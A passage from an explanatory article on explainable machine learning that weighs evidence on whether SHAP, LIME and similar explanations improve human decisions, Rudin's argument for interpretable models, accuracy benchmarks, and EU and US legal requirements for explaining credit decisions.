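Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. Over-reliance on a model means following it when it is wrong. If explanations make people more confident but no more accurate, over-reliance may be a reason, but the same result can occur without it.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and compare two ways in which an explanation could affect a reviewer:

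| | No explanation | Explanation increases reliance | Explanation changes no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the reviewer follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 70 | 74 | 70 |
| Times the reviewer follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 | 82 |

Accuracy is 82% in all three columns. In the middle column, the reviewer accepts more of the model's mistakes and also more of its correct answers, and the two effects cancel out. In the last column, the reviewer makes the same decisions and may only feel surer about them. This could be an improvement if the reviewer had been less confident than 82% accuracy justified.

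To distinguish these cases, researchers have to count how often people follow the model's wrong answers with and without an explanation. The published results give average effects on accuracy and confidence instead. In these results, accuracy fell sharply when the model's score was further from the truth, which suggests that people relied on the score. However, this figure combines reviews with and without explanations, and the cases that mislead a model may be hard for people too.

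Marusich and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their text explanations made people follow a language model more often, even when it was wrong. Bar charts of SHAP values may not have the same effect, since fluent text can persuade people in ways that a chart does not.

### How much an explanation could help

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because there was little to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose working out the largest possible gain before testing an explanation on people. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every combination of features relates to the outcome and always makes the best choice. The largest possible gain is

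Δ = R(features) − R(nothing)

where R(features) is the ideal decision-maker's average result when they see each case's features, and R(nothing) is their average result when they know only how common each outcome is.

Suppose each score in the loan model is the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the eight kinds of applicant are equally common. A decision is correct if the officer approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Without any information about individuals, the best policy is to refuse everyone, which is correct 65% of the time. With all three features, the best policy is the bank's own rule, which is correct 80% of the time, so Δ is 15 percentage points.

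No explanation of the model can take an officer above 80%. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation from a method such as SHAP adds no information for an ideal decision-maker who already has the features, because the method calculates it from those features and the model's output. An explanation can only help real people use information they would otherwise overlook or misjudge. The limit is higher if the officer knows something the model does not, perhaps from meeting the applicant, because an explanation could then help the officer see when to use that knowledge.

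The possible gain also depends on what people do without the explanation. An officer who already follows the bank's rule is right 80% of the time and has nothing to gain from an explanation. One who approves everyone with a high income is right 65% of the time, and an explanation showing that debt must also be low could add up to 15 percentage points. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend first testing a few people without explanations to find out what information they fail to use.

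They applied this approach to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The analysis suggests this was because the explanations contained almost no useful information that people were not already using. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13.

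However, highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 10. Random highlighting contains no information about which words the model used, so most of LIME's apparent benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading.

Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Because this result is an average over many tasks, it could include some where explanations help and others where people had nothing to gain.

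### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments found clear benefits. In the original tests of LIME, after seeing the explanations, most students recognised that a classifier was using snow to identify wolves. People estimating house prices or salaries also made smaller errors with step-by-step comparisons than with simpler explanations.

People predicted more accurately after Jalali and colleagues showed them more cases near the boundary between two classes, including some the model had got wrong. Correct predictions rose from 42% to 65% with LIME and from 34% to 52% with SHAP. The number of people who recognised both a home's true class and the model's mistake rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP. Participants answered the same questions about the same two homes both times, and no group repeated the task without the extra cases, so practice may account for part of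 the gain.

Baer and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance and improve decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Guo and colleagues, reduced over-reliance with "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they accept the AI's advice. Their result suggests that when and how people see the advice can matter, as well as what the explanation contains.

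In several of the successful experiments, people could check the explanation against something they knew or could see. People know that snow is not part of a wolf, and those who have seen a model's mistakes know where to expect more of them. Baer and colleagues describe a bird identification experiment that fits this pattern, in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts, who were presumably less able to spot the errors in them.

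Fok and Weld go further and argue that explanations help people decide only if people can use them to verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation can also help by showing that the model is unreliable, which prompts people to rely on their own knowledge. On either view, a SHAP chart that shows only four features gives a fraud analyst little help when the model uses 54, as the card fraud model did. The analyst may notice a feature that should not matter, but has no easy way to check whether a plausible feature mattered as much as its bar indicates.

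## What to use when a decision must be explained

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, nobody should have to rely on a post-hoc explanation. She wants organisations to build models that people can read, which she calls interpretable. Her main argument runs as follows:

- A surrogate can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the black box.
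- The surrogate is therefore wrong for some cases, and users don't know which. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten.
- Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same features.
- Readable models are often just as accurate when the data have meaningful features, so there is usually little to gain from a black box.

The point about perfect surrogates is correct, but not every explanation is a surrogate. "You would have been approved with lower debt" is true of the applicant with high income, high debt and long employment, (1,0,1), although it describes only one change. Exact SHAP values also accurately describe one comparison. These explanations are incomplete, but they may still answer the applicant's question.

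Users can also learn where a surrogate fails by measuring its fidelity separately for each group. In the loan example, all the errors fell in two small groups, so an auditor who doesn't think to check those groups will miss the errors.

Rudin gives an example of a surrogate with the wrong features, involving COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

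She also prefers readable models for reasons that don't concern faithfulness. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. A readable alternative predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

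### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The strongest readable model for tabular data is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It adds up one curve for each feature and can include terms for pairs of features, so it could reproduce the loan model exactly. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBM averaged an AUROC of 0.9080 on 24 real data sets, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. The more compact rule-based models that the paper proposes did somewhat worse.

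Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate alternative, though. *TabArena* (2025) is a public leaderboard that scores methods on 51 data sets. One of its measures, improvability, is the average percentage by which the best method's error on each data set is lower than a given method's. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the results as of November 2026.

| Method | Improvability, 2025 | Improvability, November 2026 |
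|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 31.4% | 34.6% |
| EBM | 15.0% | 21.2% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| Lowest on the leaderboard | 6.4% | 3.3% |

EBM's competitors improved, mainly because of tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. EBM itself probably didn't get worse. For a yes/no prediction, the error is 1 minus AUROC, so raising an EBM's AUROC from 0.900 to about 0.921 would remove 21% of its error. Whether that improvement matters depends on the decision.

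Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, is a simpler readable model than EBM. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes that it is still the standard in regulated consumer lending. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared it with newer methods in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. On six data sets adjusted so that 15% of borrowers defaulted, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for the foundation model TabPFN-3. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, TabPFN-3 would therefore rank the defaulter as riskier about 78% of the time, and logistic regression about 72%.

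The ranking changed when defaults were very rare. At a default rate of 0.25%, logistic regression (0.689) slightly outperformed CatBoost (0.683), though TabPFN-3 still led (0.718). TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 of the study's data sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A bank can correct this kind of error afterwards if it checks for it.

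A lender may be able to use a readable model that is more accurate than logistic regression. On data from the loan platform Lending Club, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that EBM performed at least as well as XGBoost, another boosted-tree model. Cutting the number of features from 86 to 10 reduced accuracy only slightly. A black box can also help build its readable replacement. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to find which features interact, then adds those interactions to an additive model. For the loan model, the only interaction it would need to find is the one between income and debt.

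It is hard to predict which readable model will work best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBM and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models can require more computing and expertise, but thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when mistakes are serious.

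Benchmarks may also understate the value of readability because they keep the data fixed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding problems in the data and correcting them.

### Models that people cannot replace

An applicant can't make the bank use another model, and an outside auditor usually can't either. Even the bank may depend on a supplier. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that all of TabArena's top ten were foundation models or systems that build and combine models automatically. Baesens and colleagues warn that a bank relying on an external model may face changes it didn't choose, while remaining responsible for explaining its decisions.

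Foundation models take the bank's past loans as an input each time they make a prediction, so changing those records can change an applicant's score even if nobody retrains the model. The bank should therefore keep the records it used for a decision along with the explanation.

To address secrecy, Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

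Some critics think readable models are inadequate for many real problems. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* takes this view and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's proposed ban would not apply where the black box performs better, so it conflicts with this argument less than it seems to. Deciding what counts as equal performance is harder than reconciling the two positions.

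In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained models to identify expensive houses for tax inspectors to check. The best black box and the best readable model differed by about one percentage point in overall accuracy. But inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses, and among the quarter that each model ranked highest, the black box was right 85% of the time and the readable model 78%. Whether Rudin's ban applies could therefore depend on which measure is used.

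### Readable models that people misread

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand readable models better than black boxes. In one study, 168 people who worked in education saw models that predicted which students would fail. In another, 168 people who worked in property saw models that predicted which houses were expensive. Each participant saw one black box, with or without a SHAP chart, and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula. For each model, they predicted the output for one case and named the model's most important feature overall.

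Black-box and readable models did not differ significantly on either task, and participants found the readable models more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top as the most important, even when it wasn't.

These results show that people can misread a readable model, but they are weak evidence that black boxes are equally easy to understand. Everyone saw a summary of which features mattered most overall, so people could name the top feature without understanding how the model combined features. Some also misunderstood this task and chose the feature that mattered most for the case in front of them rather than overall. The black box they saw was a random forest that was no more accurate than the decision tree, not the model that was right 85% of the time.

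Someone who reads a decision tree correctly may still get a reason that is longer than necessary. Suppose the bank uses a tree that tests income first and then debt. The path for the applicant (1,0,1) is "high income, high debt, declined", but high debt alone guarantees refusal. *No silver bullet* argues that reasons read from trees and rule lists can contain many such unnecessary conditions, and that a computer should remove them. For these models, a computer can do so quickly and exactly. A readable model therefore still needs explanations, but it makes correct ones much easier to produce.

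### What the law asks for

European law requires explanations to be both faithful and usable. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. According to State and colleagues, when such decisions are allowed, for example because a contract requires them, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in the regulation's preamble, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right was binding. France and Hungary wrote such a right into their own laws.

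In its February 2025 ruling on the Austrian phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that an explanation must cover the procedure actually applied and must be concise and intelligible. A plausible letter that gives the wrong reason fails the first requirement. Even a lender with a readable model may have to write a separate explanation, because a full list of coefficients can fail the second.

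The GDPR's preamble also protects trade secrets. But State and colleagues cite guidance from European data protection authorities under which companies can't use this protection to refuse to provide information. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system.

In the United States, lenders give their reasons for refusing credit in an adverse action notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) distinguishes two possible meanings of "reason" in these notices. A reason could be a feature that accounts for the gap between the applicant's score and those of accepted applicants, or one that adds evidence of default once the lender knows the rest of the record.

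For the loan applicant (0,0,1), with low income, high debt and long employment, the two meanings lead to very different notices. Under the first, which compares the applicant with approved applicants, low income and high debt each account for −0.30. Under the second, each adds nothing once the bank knows the other, so the bank would have no reason to give for the refusal. A notice could avoid this problem by stating the rule that approval requires both high income and low debt.

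### Matching the method to the question

A sensible first step is to train a readable model and compare it with the black box on the measure that matters for the decision. If the loss in performance is acceptable, the readable model is the better choice. Otherwise, the best explanation method depends on what people need to know.

| Task | Suitable method | Check first | What to tell the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
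| Debugging a model | SHAP or LIME, to find suspicious features | Repeat the run, then change those features and query the model | Which features stayed near the top, and whether changing them had an effect |
| Giving a customer reasons | The model's own rule if it is readable; otherwise SHAP compared with approved applicants | Query the model with each reason removed, alone and together | The comparison group, and whether several conditions must hold at once |
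| Advising on what to change | Direct queries for changes that lead to approval | Test the exact changes on the current model | That the model may change, and that other routes may exist |
| Auditing for bias | Outcomes by group and direct queries, with a surrogate to suggest where to look | Measure the surrogate's fidelity on held-out cases in each group | The number of cases and the margin of error for each group |

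When debugging, developers can treat an attribution as a hypothesis to test. Rudin points out that someone with a black box and a separate explanation has two models to troubleshoot, so an odd result may come from either. Changing the suspicious feature and querying the black box again helps show which model produced the odd result.

Reasons and advice need separate checks, because either reason for refusing the applicant (0,0,1) would be bad advice on its own. Rudin also objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. One applicant may expect a pay rise, while another may find it easier to pay off a loan. If the model would approve an applicant after any of several changes, the lender should suggest more than one.

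For a bias audit, the auditor can compare the black box's approval rates across groups without a surrogate. A surrogate may help explain a difference, but the COMPAS dispute shows why its features don't prove which features the black box uses. If the surrogate uses race, the auditor still has to find out whether the black box does. If race is an input to the black box, the auditor can change it while keeping the other inputs the same. If it isn't, the black box may still treat groups differently through features correlated with race.

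### Reporting several runs

SHAP explanations can change between runs, so Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. They reported that SHAP took roughly ten seconds per person. At that speed, running it five times for one refused applicant would take less than a minute, but doing so for all 9,000 borrowers in their test would take five days.

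Each run should draw a new random sample of background rows instead of reusing a fixed seed. If SHAP evaluates every coalition, averaging five runs with 100 rows each gives the same values as one run with all 500 rows. The average is therefore a better estimate than any single run, and the differences between runs show how uncertain the ranking is.

A count of how often each feature appeared among the main reasons is more useful than a standard deviation, which doesn't show whether the order of the features changed. For the applicant (1,0,1), a bank might record that debt came first in all 20 runs, while income and employment changed places in one. The customer doesn't need these counts, but the letter shouldn't rank two reasons whose order depends on the sample.

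Five matching runs are weak evidence of stability. With random samples of 100 rows, income overtakes employment for this applicant in about 6% of runs, so five runs have a 73% chance of showing no change in the order of the two. In general, five identical rankings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a ranking that changes in up to 45% of runs. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 identical runs.

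More runs can't correct a poor choice of comparison group, such as the one that put short employment first for the applicant with none of the three advantages.
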